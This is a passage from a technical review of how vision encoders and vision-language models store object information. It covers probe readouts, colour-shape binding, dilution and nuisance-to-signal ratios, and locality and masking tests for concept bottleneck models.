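A probe that counts colours and shapes perfectly, but can't tell which colour goes with which shape, could still classify many scenes correctly. When the target is a red circle, the scene has two to four circles and one to three upright triangles, so choosing the more common shape, and guessing when they tie, is right 78% of the time. The scene also has two to four more red objects than the random distractors alone would provide. By a rough calculation, the most common of the possible target colours is the right one about 91% of the time with 10 to 19 distractors and 68% with 40 or more. The probe would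 then classify about 71% of the less crowded scenes and 53% of the most crowded ones correctly, compared with 65.7% and 44.8% for the averaging readout.

The results by type of lure fit this explanation. Going from one to three lures of the target's shape raised the averaging readout's accuracy by 28.4 points, and adding lures of the other shape lowered it by 24.9. Accuracy with attention stayed between 97% and 99% throughout.

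An edit leaves all these counts unchanged, so a probe that used only counts would give the same answer before and after it. One of the two answers would be wrong, so paired accuracy would be zero. The paired test therefore shows that the global probes relied mostly on counts. It doesn't show that the global vectors lack the right combination of colour and shape. Because counts were useful in training, the probes may not have learned to use that combination even if the vectors contain it.

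### The dilution argument

Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain the failure of averaging by dilution. Suppose an edit changes $M$ of the $N$ tokens and leaves the rest alone. If $\Delta x_i$ is the change in token $i$, and $\overline{\Delta x}$ is the mean change over the $M$ affected tokens, the average changes by

$$\Delta z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta x_i = \frac{M}{N}\,\overline{\Delta x}$$

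The target is about 28 pixels wide, or two patches, because the paper's appendix gives 14 pixels as the distance from its centre to its edge. It usually spans three patches in each direction, so editing it moves the average over all 729 patches by 9/729, or 1.2%, of the mean change in the target's own tokens. In squared distance, the average's change is about 6,600 times smaller than the change in those tokens. If attention puts 90% of its weight on the target, and the weights don't shift with the edit, its output moves by about 90% of the mean change, or 73 times as far as the average. If 14 pixels were the target's full width, it would usually overlap four patches, and the average would move by only 4/729, or 0.5%, of the mean change.

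Shrinking the change doesn't by itself remove any information, since a probe can use weights that are 81 times larger. The problem is that the average also includes the distractors, which are the same size as the target and just as diluted. Let $D$ be the squared change that the edit makes in the target's tokens, and $V$ the variance that each of $K$ distractors contributes in its own tokens. If the distractors vary independently, then

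$$\frac{\text{variation from distractors}}{\text{change from the edit}} \approx \frac{K\,(M/N)^2\,V}{(M/N)^2\,D} = \frac{KV}{D}$$

The fraction $M/N$ cancels, so the target is hard to read from the average more because of the number of other objects that vary than because it covers a small share of the image.

The edits also break the assumption that only the target's tokens change, because they swap the target's attributes with another object's. In the example above, the circle's tokens go from red to yellow and the star's go from yellow to red. If a token encoded colour and shape as separate terms that add together, the two changes would cancel and the average would stay the same.

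The shape-only task doesn't have this problem. All the objects are black, there are no lures, and an edit changes only the target, from a circle to a triangle or the reverse. The target is about half as wide as in the colour task, and the distractors can be up to 11.5 times its size, so dilution should do more harm. Yet the average reached 58.9%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. If mistakes on the two scenes of a pair were independent, that would mean about 77% accuracy on each. The average therefore keeps some evidence of a very small shape. The probe has to detect a shape in this task but not match it with a colour, so the average may handle matching worst.

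It also shows that a low probe score doesn't always mean the information is missing. On scenes that contained only the target, the averaging probe with a hidden layer was right 49.2% of the time, no better than chance, while a linear probe on the same vectors was right 86.8% of the time. Both probes had trained only on crowded scenes, and the one with a hidden layer failed to generalize to these.

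### The nuisance-to-signal ratio

To measure the same effect without a probe, Michalkiewicz and colleagues compare how much a readout changes when the label changes with how much it varies when only the distractors do. They first rescale each of the readout's $d$ numbers to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the training scenes. Writing $\tilde z$ for the result, the signal is the mean squared change between a scene $I$ and its edited copy $I'$:

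$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \tilde z(I') - \tilde z(I)\rVert^2\right]$$

For the nuisance, they drew 16 versions of each test scene with the same target and the same numbers of distractors and lures, but with new positions, colours and shapes for everything except the target. The nuisance is the variance over these versions, averaged over the $d$ numbers and over scenes:

$$N_{\text{nuis}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\text{Var}\,(\tilde z_j)\right], \qquad \text{NSR} = \frac{N_{\text{nuis}}}{S}$$

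(They also add a tiny constant to $S$ to avoid dividing by zero.) The table compares the least and most crowded scenes.

| Readout | Accuracy (%), 10–19 distractors | Accuracy (%), 40 or more | NSR, 10–19 distractors | NSR, 40 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | 61.9 | 42.2 | 7.10 | 14.96 |
| Average | 65.7 | 44.8 | 6.97 | 15.40 |
| Learned attention | 99.1 | 96.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Annotated region | 99.8 | 99.1 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

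For the average, the ratio roughly doubles while the number of distractors triples, so it grows with clutter as predicted above, though more slowly. Nuisance and signal are equal at a ratio of 0.5, rather than the 1 used by Michalkiewicz and colleagues, because the mean squared difference between two random versions of a scene is twice their variance. Attention and the annotated region are still below 0.5, and the global readouts are further above it than they are above 1.

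A linear probe can succeed even when the ratio is high. Suppose a readout has 100 numbers, and the label changes only the first, by 2, while the distractors affect only the other 99, each with a variance of 1. The signal is 0.04, the nuisance is 0.99, and the ratio is about 25. A linear probe could still read the label perfectly from the first number, because the ratio averages over all directions and a probe can use a single direction that separates the labels. The link between high ratios and low accuracy in these scenes is consistent with dilution, but it doesn't prove that dilution caused the errors.

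### Photographs

The third task uses photographs with two objects of the same kind but different colours, such as a brown animal above a white one. Each photograph has two questions, "What color is the above animal?" and "What color is the below animal?", and both answers have to be right. The attention readout computes its vector $q$ from the question, so it can select different tokens for each question. With the global readouts, the probe receives the same image vector both times, together with the question.

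Attention scored 17.0%, about four times the score of the global readouts, which were barely better than a probe that received only the question. On average, attention put 62% of its weight on a single patch. It reached 25.4% with SigLIP 2.

The annotated region scored only 33.0%. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute this mostly to the noisy boxes and colour labels, and to the paired scoring, which counts a pair as wrong if either answer is wrong. A 33% paired score corresponds to about 57% on single questions if the errors are independent.

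It's also unclear what this score measures. The main text says the readout pools tokens of the full photograph inside the box, but the appendix says the researchers cut out the box, stretched it to 384 by 384 pixels and used that as the input. If the appendix is right, the encoder never processed the rest of the photograph and split the object into many more patches, so the score isn't an upper limit on what the original tokens contain.

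### What the annotated region and attention show

In the drawn scenes, the annotated region's 99.3% is strong evidence that the tokens over the target contain its colour and shape in a usable form, but not that other tokens lack them. To test that, we could train the same probe on tokens over a distractor, in scenes where the lures don't depend on the target. If the probe still identified the target, attention inside SigLIP must have spread the information.

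The gap between the region and the average also reflects a difference in the tasks. The region readout is given the target's location and only has to read its colour and shape, while the probe on the average also has to work out which object is the target. Giving that probe the target's coordinates would make the comparison fairer, though the probe would still need a way to use them.

Learned attention has to find the target without help, so its 93.5% is more impressive, but it's also a stronger probe. This is mainly because it can choose among tokens before adding them up, since the vector $q$ adds only 1,152 adjustable numbers to the roughly 148,000 in the hidden-layer probe. For example, it could give a token one point for the target shape and another for the target colour. The target would get two points and each lure one, and softmax would turn that difference into a much larger weight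 for the target. This requires only that an object's colour and shape appear in the same tokens, not that any token has a special code for "red circle".

Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues (*SpaRRTa*, 2026) compared three readouts on a question that cannot be answered from one region alone. They rendered near-photographic scenes in five environments, such as a forest and a city, and trained each readout to classify whether one object was left of, right of, in front of or behind another. They discarded scenes in which the direction was ambiguous. The first readout averages the patch tokens and applies a linear classifier, the second computes a single attention map, and the third uses four attention queries. The table shows accuracy for directions defined from the camera's point of view, averaged over the environments; guessing would give 25%.

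| Encoder | Average | One attention map | Four queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.3 | 59.5 | 63.5 |
| DeiT | 52.4 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| MAE | 59.9 | 84.9 | 92.6 |
| DINOv2, base | 60.5 | 88.1 | 93.2 |
| DINOv3 | 63.6 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| DINOv2 with registers, large | 69.7 | 86.5 | 95.2 |
| VGGT, large | 56.0 | 87.9 | 96.2 |

The averaging probe has 4,612 adjustable weights and the probe with a single attention map has only 769 more, so probe size can't explain most of the improvement. The version with four queries has 77,380 weights, and its extra gain is harder to interpret because it could come from the larger size or from the probe's ability to keep the two objects in separate parts of its output, which a question about their relation seems to require.

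The choice of readout changes the ranking. VGGT started from the large DINOv2 with registers and was trained further on 3D tasks. It scores almost 14 points lower than that DINOv2 model with averaging, but one point higher with four queries. Someone who tested only the average would conclude that 3D training had damaged the network's spatial information.

All of these probes were tested on an easier task than judging spatial relations in general. Kargin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each set of objects and tested it in the same environment, with new positions. A query could therefore learn to detect one particular tree, so good scores don't show that the same probe would work for other objects. VGGT's accuracy with four queries fell to 76.7% when the probes had to predict direction from the point of view of a person in the scene.

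### Target and background objects in CLEVR

In a vision-language model, a question can also select an object. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed CLEVR scenes to three such models and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained linear probes on the hidden state from which the model produces its one-word answer, using the best layer for each attribute.

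For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes identified the target's shape every time, its colour 85% of the time, its material 84% and its size 89%. The scenes have no correlations between objects, but the question always names the target's shape, and 89% of the questions give at least one other attribute, so the probes can get much of this information from the words. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore scored mentioned and unmentioned attributes separately. The probes did better on the mentioned attributes, but they also predicted the unmentioned ones above chance, using information that must have come from the image.

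No question mentions the background objects. Their label records whether at least one has a property, such as being metal. Across the three models, the scores for colour, shape, material and size ranged from 0.56 to 0.87, with a baseline of 0.5. Fedzechkina and colleagues say the hidden states predict nearly all attributes with near-ceiling accuracy, which seems too generous for the lower scores.

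The target score minus the background score is not a valid measure of preference for the target, because the target label describes a single object that the question already partly describes, while the background label describes a group of two to nine objects. A probe can also predict that something in the background is metal without any information about which object it is.

### Which colour belongs to which object

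Koishigarina and colleagues tested this matching of attributes to objects, usually called binding, in CLIP's global vectors. They rendered CLEVR scenes with two objects of different shapes and trained one linear probe per shape. The cube probe, for example, predicts the cube's colour from the vector for the whole image. The test scenes contain only colour-shape combinations that were missing from training.

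The probes were right 96% of the time on CLEVR and 95% on PUG:SPARE. Guessing among eight colours would give 12%, but a better baseline is a vector that records both colours without matching them to objects. A probe on that vector would have to guess between the two colours. It would be right about 56% of the time on CLEVR, rather than 50%, because the objects sometimes have the same colour. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder only to predict which colours were present, and probes on its vectors reached 66%. CLIP's 96% is much higher than either figure, so its global vector must record which object has which colour.

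CLIP nevertheless does badly at matching images with text. On CLEVR, it chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A learned linear transformation of the text vectors raised this to 95% without changing the image vectors. A failure to match captions is therefore poor evidence that the image vector lacks the information.

The colour probes did worse as the number of objects increased, falling to about 60% in scenes of up to ten. The test also gets stricter with more objects, because if there are three cubes, the probe has to predict all their colours.

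In another experiment, each scene had green spheres and red cubes, and half of the scenes also had one red sphere. Linear classifiers detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes with up to 35 objects. This result is less convincing as evidence of binding, because a linear classifier could detect the red sphere by subtracting the number of cubes from the number of red objects. The difference is one if the red sphere is present and zero if it is not. The vector would need to contain precise counts of colours and shapes, although counting that precisely in a crowded scene would be difficult.

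These results only partly conflict with the claim that global vectors lose binding. Both studies tested a large CLIP model with 14-pixel patches, and its summary vector scored at most 8.7% on Michalkiewicz and colleagues' paired test. But their scenes have at least 11 objects instead of two, and the target covers about half a percent of the image. Their lures also made counting a useful strategy during training, whereas counting does not help decide which colour belongs to the cube in the two-object CLEVR scenes. Training the global probes on crowded scenes with lures drawn independently of the target would show how much of the failure comes from crowding and how much from the counting shortcut.

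## Altering the image inside and outside the region

A probe's accuracy shows how well a feature predicts a label, but not which pixels the prediction depends on. To find out, researchers change part of the image, run the network again and check whether the prediction changes. For example, suppose a probe on a token over a bird's tail predicts a yellow beak, then predicts a black one after researchers recolour only the beak. The network must have carried the colour from the beak to the tail token, because a guess based on the tail's appearance would have stayed the same.

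### An accurate probe that fails a masking test

In an invented example, a probe uses a whole-image feature to classify a bird's tail as red or brown, and it is correct for 940 of 1,000 test photographs. Blurring the tail lowers this to 925. Blurring an equal area of the head lowers it to 620, and blurring an equal area of background lowers it only to 935.

The accuracy and masking results imply that the feature predicts tail colour and that the probe's answers depend mostly on the head, probably because the head indicates the species. The feature may still contain the tail's colour, since the probe may not have needed it. Training a second probe on photographs with blurred heads would test this. If that probe were right 85% of the time, and no better than chance once the tails were blurred too, the network must be passing the tail's colour to the feature.

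### Concept bottleneck models and local regions

Much of the work on such tests uses concept bottleneck models, which score named attributes, or concepts, and then predict the class from those scores. If such a model mistakes a raven for a gull, a person can find the concept it scored wrongly, such as "black wing", and correct the score.

The score for "black wing" only helps if it depends on the wing. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) calls this property locality. It defines a concept's local region as a minimal set of pixels that is enough to predict the concept fully. A model respects locality if pixels outside the region don't affect the concept's score.

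With class-level labels, this definition can pick out the wrong pixels. A distinctive head is enough to predict tail colour, so the head would count as the local region for tail colour. In practice, Raman and colleagues avoid this by using the known positions of parts and objects.

The experiments use three sets of images. In the simplest, each picture has one, two, four or eight locations, with a square or a triangle at each. Every location has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes at different locations are independent, so the rest of the image doesn't help a network predict the shape at a given location. The other two sets are CUB, with the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues selected as the concepts, and COCO photographs, with ten kinds of object as the concepts.

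### Worst-case changes outside the region

Locality leakage measures how far a concept's score can move when the pixels in its region stay fixed and the others can take any value. If $g_j(x)$ is the score for concept $j$ in image $x$, $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ is the concept's local region, and there are $k$ concepts, then

$$h_{\text{leak}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x'\,:\;x'_a = x_a \text{ for all } a\in\mathcal{L}_j(x)} \left|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\right|$$

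Raman and colleagues search for the worst $x'$ by gradient descent. They trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers on the pictures of shapes, and all of them predicted the concepts perfectly. Leakage was still at least 0.4 in every network and above 0.9 in those with seven layers. Deeper networks usually also have more weights and wider receptive fields, but the seven-layer networks still had a leakage of 1.0 when the researchers held either constant. Greater depth didn't raise leakage in networks without convolutions, though those results varied a lot between training runs.

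Changes to the training didn't help much. Networks trained for 30 or more passes through the data had perfect accuracy and a leakage of at least 0.9. A strong penalty on large weights reduced leakage to 0.5 but also hurt accuracy. With training on adversarial examples, leakage was between 0.6 and 0.9.

The formula doesn't require the altered image to be realistic. Raman and colleagues respond with a version that penalises distance from the original, and they still find slightly altered pictures with leakage near 1. This answers only part of the objection, because the optimiser still selects these small changes to have the largest possible effect. Leakage therefore measures how much the outside pixels *could* influence a score, which may be far more than they do in ordinary photographs. A low value doesn't rule out a large influence, since the search may miss the change with the largest effect.

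### Swapping in another photograph

Locality intervention avoids unrealistic images by comparing $x$ only with other images in the collection $X$ that have the same value $c_j$ for the concept:

$$h_{\text{int}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x'\in X\,:\;c_j(x') = c_j(x)} \left|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\right|$$

Raman and colleagues tested whether varied training data helps by training models on 25% to 100% of the concept combinations in each dataset. With half the combinations, the measure fell to 0.06 for the pictures with eight shapes and to 0.14 for CUB and COCO.

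However, the formula swaps the whole image, so the region changes as well. Suppose a network uses only the tail, and gives "red tail" a score of 0.95 for a sharp photograph and 0.55 for a blurry one. The measure is then at least 0.40, even though nothing outside the tail affects the score. Another network might identify the species from the head and infer the tail colour from the species. If it always did so correctly and with full confidence, the measure would be zero. The problem is smaller for the drawn shapes if all the triangles at a location look alike, because the swap then leaves the region unchanged.

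In photographs, the measure mostly reflects how consistent and accurate the scores are. Varied training data may therefore improve the measure simply by making the scores more accurate, especially since leaving out combinations also reduces the number of training images. A better test would keep the tail's pixels and replace only the rest of the bird, which is easier in generated scenes than in photographs.

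### Covering the part or another part

The masking measures compare what happens when the network loses the right region with what happens when it loses a different one. Let $M_i(x)$ be the image with the region of concept $i$ covered, and $S_j$ the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with the region of concept $j$. Then

$$h_{\text{rel}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|g_j(M_j(x)) - g_j(x)\right|$$

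$$h_{\text{irr}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\left|g_j(M_i(x)) - g_j(x)\right|$$

A model that respects locality should score high on relevant masking and low on irrelevant masking. In COCO, Raman and colleagues blacked out the box around the object. In CUB, they blacked out the pixels within 30% of the image's width from the annotated point, except those closer to another part.

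The comparison covered the basic concept bottleneck model and three variants. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector, which gives the class predictor more information than a single score. ProbCBM also uses vectors and estimates their uncertainty. A label-free model gets its concepts from a language model and needs no human concept labels.

| Images | Model | Leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
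|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Basic, seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Basic, seven layers | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Basic, seven layers | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
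| COCO | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the shapes, the basic model has the worst possible leakage but almost ideal masking scores. Suppose a network uses only the right location and, when that location is blank, gives "square" a score of $p$ and "triangle" a score of $q$. Covering a square changes the two scores by $1-p$ and $q$, and covering a triangle changes them by $p$ and $1-q$. If both shapes are equally common, the average change is exactly 0.5 for any $p$ and $q$, which matches the basic model's score of 0.500.

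Raman and colleagues recommend CEM and ProbCBM partly because they have lower leakage. But on the shapes, these models' scores change almost as much when the mask covers the wrong location as when it covers the right one, so they do worse than the basic model by the masking test. According to the caption, the researchers left out masking for the shapes, but the table includes it. ProbCBM looks better on COCO, where relevant masking has three times the effect of irrelevant masking, compared with 1.5 times for the basic model. However, the absolute difference between the two effects is smaller for ProbCBM (0.016) than for the basic model (0.049).

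For CUB, the closeness of the two scores is better evidence than their low values. Raman and colleagues say masking reduces accuracy by at most 15%, but the formulas average changes in the concept scores, including those for absent concepts. Suppose a bird has 20 of 100 concepts, and covering the relevant part lowers each of those 20 scores from 1 to 0 without affecting the others. The average would be only 0.20, even though the model is perfectly local.

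A mask can also act as a cue itself. A black disc over a tail may look like a black tail, and a network that has never seen such discs may respond oddly to one anywhere in the image. Raman and colleagues repeated the CUB test using the average pixel values of the training set instead of black, and again found no difference between relevant and irrelevant masks. They also varied the disc's radius for tail colour and shape. Confident predictions changed more as the disc grew, but even large discs changed them little. Raman and colleagues suggest that the models use the colour of the chest to predict the colour of the tail, which a network has to do anyway when the tail is hidden.

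These checks make it unlikely that the colour or size of the mask explains the result. They don't show how much of the change comes from disrupting the image in general. A disc placed over plain background would be a useful control for that. If a score stays high when the tail is removed, the tail isn't necessary for that score, but the network may still use it when it is visible.

### A bound on prediction from other concepts

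Raman and colleagues also give a theorem on how well a network could predict a concept without looking at its region. Suppose it already knows some other concepts perfectly, and there are $s$ rules of the form "if concept $i$ has value $r$, then concept $j$ has value $q$". Each rule applies to at least a share $\beta$ of images and is right at least $1-\alpha$ of the time when it applies. The theorem states that some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error of at most

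$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The predictor goes through the rules in order, follows the first one that applies, and answers "absent" if none does. With ten rules, $\alpha = 0.05$, and $\beta = 0.3$, the bound is 0.05 + 0.028, or about 8%.

The proof multiplies the probabilities that the individual rules don't apply, which is valid only if the rules are independent. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and correlated concepts can break the bound. For example, three known concepts might always occur together, in half of all images, while a fourth is always present when they are and present half of the time when they aren't. The bound is then 0.5³, or 12.5%, but no predictor that uses only the three known concepts can have an error below 25%. The general point still holds, since a network can predict tail colour well without the tail if enough other attributes reveal it. This doesn't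 establish whether training produces such a network.

### Locality, class leakage and spurious correlation

Raman and colleagues distinguish locality from spurious correlation. They treat spurious correlation as a problem of generalisation, while locality matters because people use the concepts as explanations. As evidence, they point out that networks failed the leakage test on the shapes, where there were no correlations to learn. They argue that a score for "red fruit" that depends on the fruit bowl no longer explains anything about red fruit, even if the context makes predictions more accurate. When a concept depends on the whole image, its local region is the whole image, so every model trivially satisfies locality.

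They also distinguish it from concept leakage, where a concept's score contains information about the class beyond the concept itself. For example, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays using a single concept score. When they trained both stages of the model together, the typical error was 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept. Predicting from the concept's true value gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The scores must therefore have contained information about severity that the concepts lack, but the errors don't show which part of the X-ray that information came from.

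Raman and colleagues found that two existing measures of unwanted information in concept scores hardly differed between networks with three and seven layers, even though locality leakage differed a lot. A connection that bypasses the bottleneck can reduce concept leakage, but it didn't reduce locality leakage. The two kinds of leakage are harder to distinguish for birds, because a tail-colour score that depends on a distinctive head both reveals the species and uses pixels outside the tail.

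### Comparing the evidence with annotated parts

Another approach is to find the pixels behind a concept's score and check whether they belong to the right part. Margeloiu and colleagues used integrated gradients, which add up each pixel's effect on the score as the input changes gradually from a reference image, here noise, to the photograph. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues show only a few birds, and they doubt that such methods suit concept bottleneck models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) warns that a single map can also look right by accident, since the same pixels may be highlighted for several other concepts.

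*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) scores how well concept maps locate the annotated parts of birds. The researchers cropped CUB photographs to the bird, computed a map for each concept with Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients at a late layer, and drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the map's peak. The score is the percentage of photographs in which the box contains the annotated part, averaged over concepts. The basic model scored 18.9% to 26.2% with five convolutional networks and 11.7% to 13.7% with three transformers. If the crops are 224 pixels wide, a common size, a box around a random point would contain a part near the middle about 16% of the time. On that assumption, the transformers did no better than chance, though the maps could be inaccurate.

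To support the maps, Huang and colleagues removed the bird's head from one photograph, and the score for "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. They also built a model that predicts concepts from separate parts of the grid, which raised the localisation score to between 42.4% and 70.5%. A higher score was likely, because the model's training explicitly encourages concepts about different parts to use different places. More convincingly, blacking out the relevant part reduced this model's concept accuracy much more than a simpler version's.

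Saralajew and colleagues can locate the evidence exactly in their BagNets because each concept score comes from a single small patch. In images 224 pixels wide, they checked whether the patch's centre was within 34 pixels of the annotated part.

| Part | Class-level labels (%) | Labels for each photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
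| Leg | 3 | 4 |

A random location would succeed about 7% of the time for a part away from the edges. With class-level labels, the network almost never uses the tail when it predicts tail attributes. The same architecture does better on the body and wing when each photograph has its own labels. A small receptive field therefore limits the size of the patch that can affect a score, but the labels influence which patch that is.

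They also blurred the part that each concept describes. In the BagNet with class-level labels, this lowered the concept's score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. The drop was 0.755 for the head and 0.135 for the other parts. In a CEM, the score dropped by only 0.034, although the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A CEM's class predictor uses the concept vectors, so the prediction can change while the scores that a person would inspect stay almost the same.

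The two models' drops aren't comparable, because the BagNet's scores range from −1 to 1 and CEM's are probabilities. A small change in a probability near 1 can also correspond to a large change in the evidence. A drop of 0.034, from 0.999 to 0.965, cuts the log-odds from 6.9 to 3.3. CEM's scores dropped almost as much when the blur covered an unrelated part, which is better evidence that the scores aren't specific to the right part. Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar result from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), where label-free models' concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted.

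Image generators are an alternative to blurs and black patches. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) strengthens or weakens a concept in small steps and marks the areas that change early and keep changing. The generated images may look more natural, but if yellow beaks usually appear with barred tails, the generator may alter both.

### Removing tokens from vision-language models

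Researchers can also remove tokens after the image encoder has processed the full photograph, leaving the pixels unchanged. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) did this with LLaVA's 576 image tokens. They replaced the tokens over a small object with the average token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs, then asked the model to describe the image or say whether the object was there. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

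| Tokens replaced | Average number | LLaVA 1.5, description | LLaVA 1.5, yes or no | LLaVA-Phi, description | LLaVA-Phi, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 47.5 | 28.5 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 86.5 |
| Object and two rings of tokens | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 89.6 | 95.5 |
| High-norm tokens | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Tokens with the highest attribution | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 61.5 | 26.6 |
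| Random tokens | 40 | 2.4 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 |

Neo and colleagues conclude that information about an object is highly localised to its position. The random control supports this, as does the finding that the 40 tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients mattered less than the object's tokens and their neighbours. The high-norm tokens had little effect, so the models don't rely much on any whole-image information in them to find a small object.

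However, Neo and colleagues kept only photographs in which the model named the object correctly but failed when noise covered it. This excludes cases where the model could guess the object from the scene, so the results can't show how common such guesses are.

The selection makes the experiment a good test of how far information spreads between tokens. Covering the object's pixels caused a failure in every photograph, but replacing its tokens made LLaVA 1.5 leave the object out of only a third of descriptions. In the rest, other tokens probably still held information about the object, and the much larger effect of including adjacent tokens suggests that most of it was in nearby tokens. The model could also have guessed some of these objects from context that the noise had disrupted. The LLaVA 1.5 figures all equal a whole number of cases out of 39 or 41, so they seem to come from about 40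 photographs, although 4,318 passed the selection.

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) applies the same kind of replacement to questions about spatial relations, and replaces an equal number of random tokens as a control. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare naming an object with locating it in three models, and also shrinks or widens the set of replaced tokens by one or two. Replacing the object's tokens hurt performance on both tasks, but it hurt locating more than naming. One possible reason is that the rest of the image can suggest that an object is present without showing exactly where it is, as a kitchen suggests a kettle.
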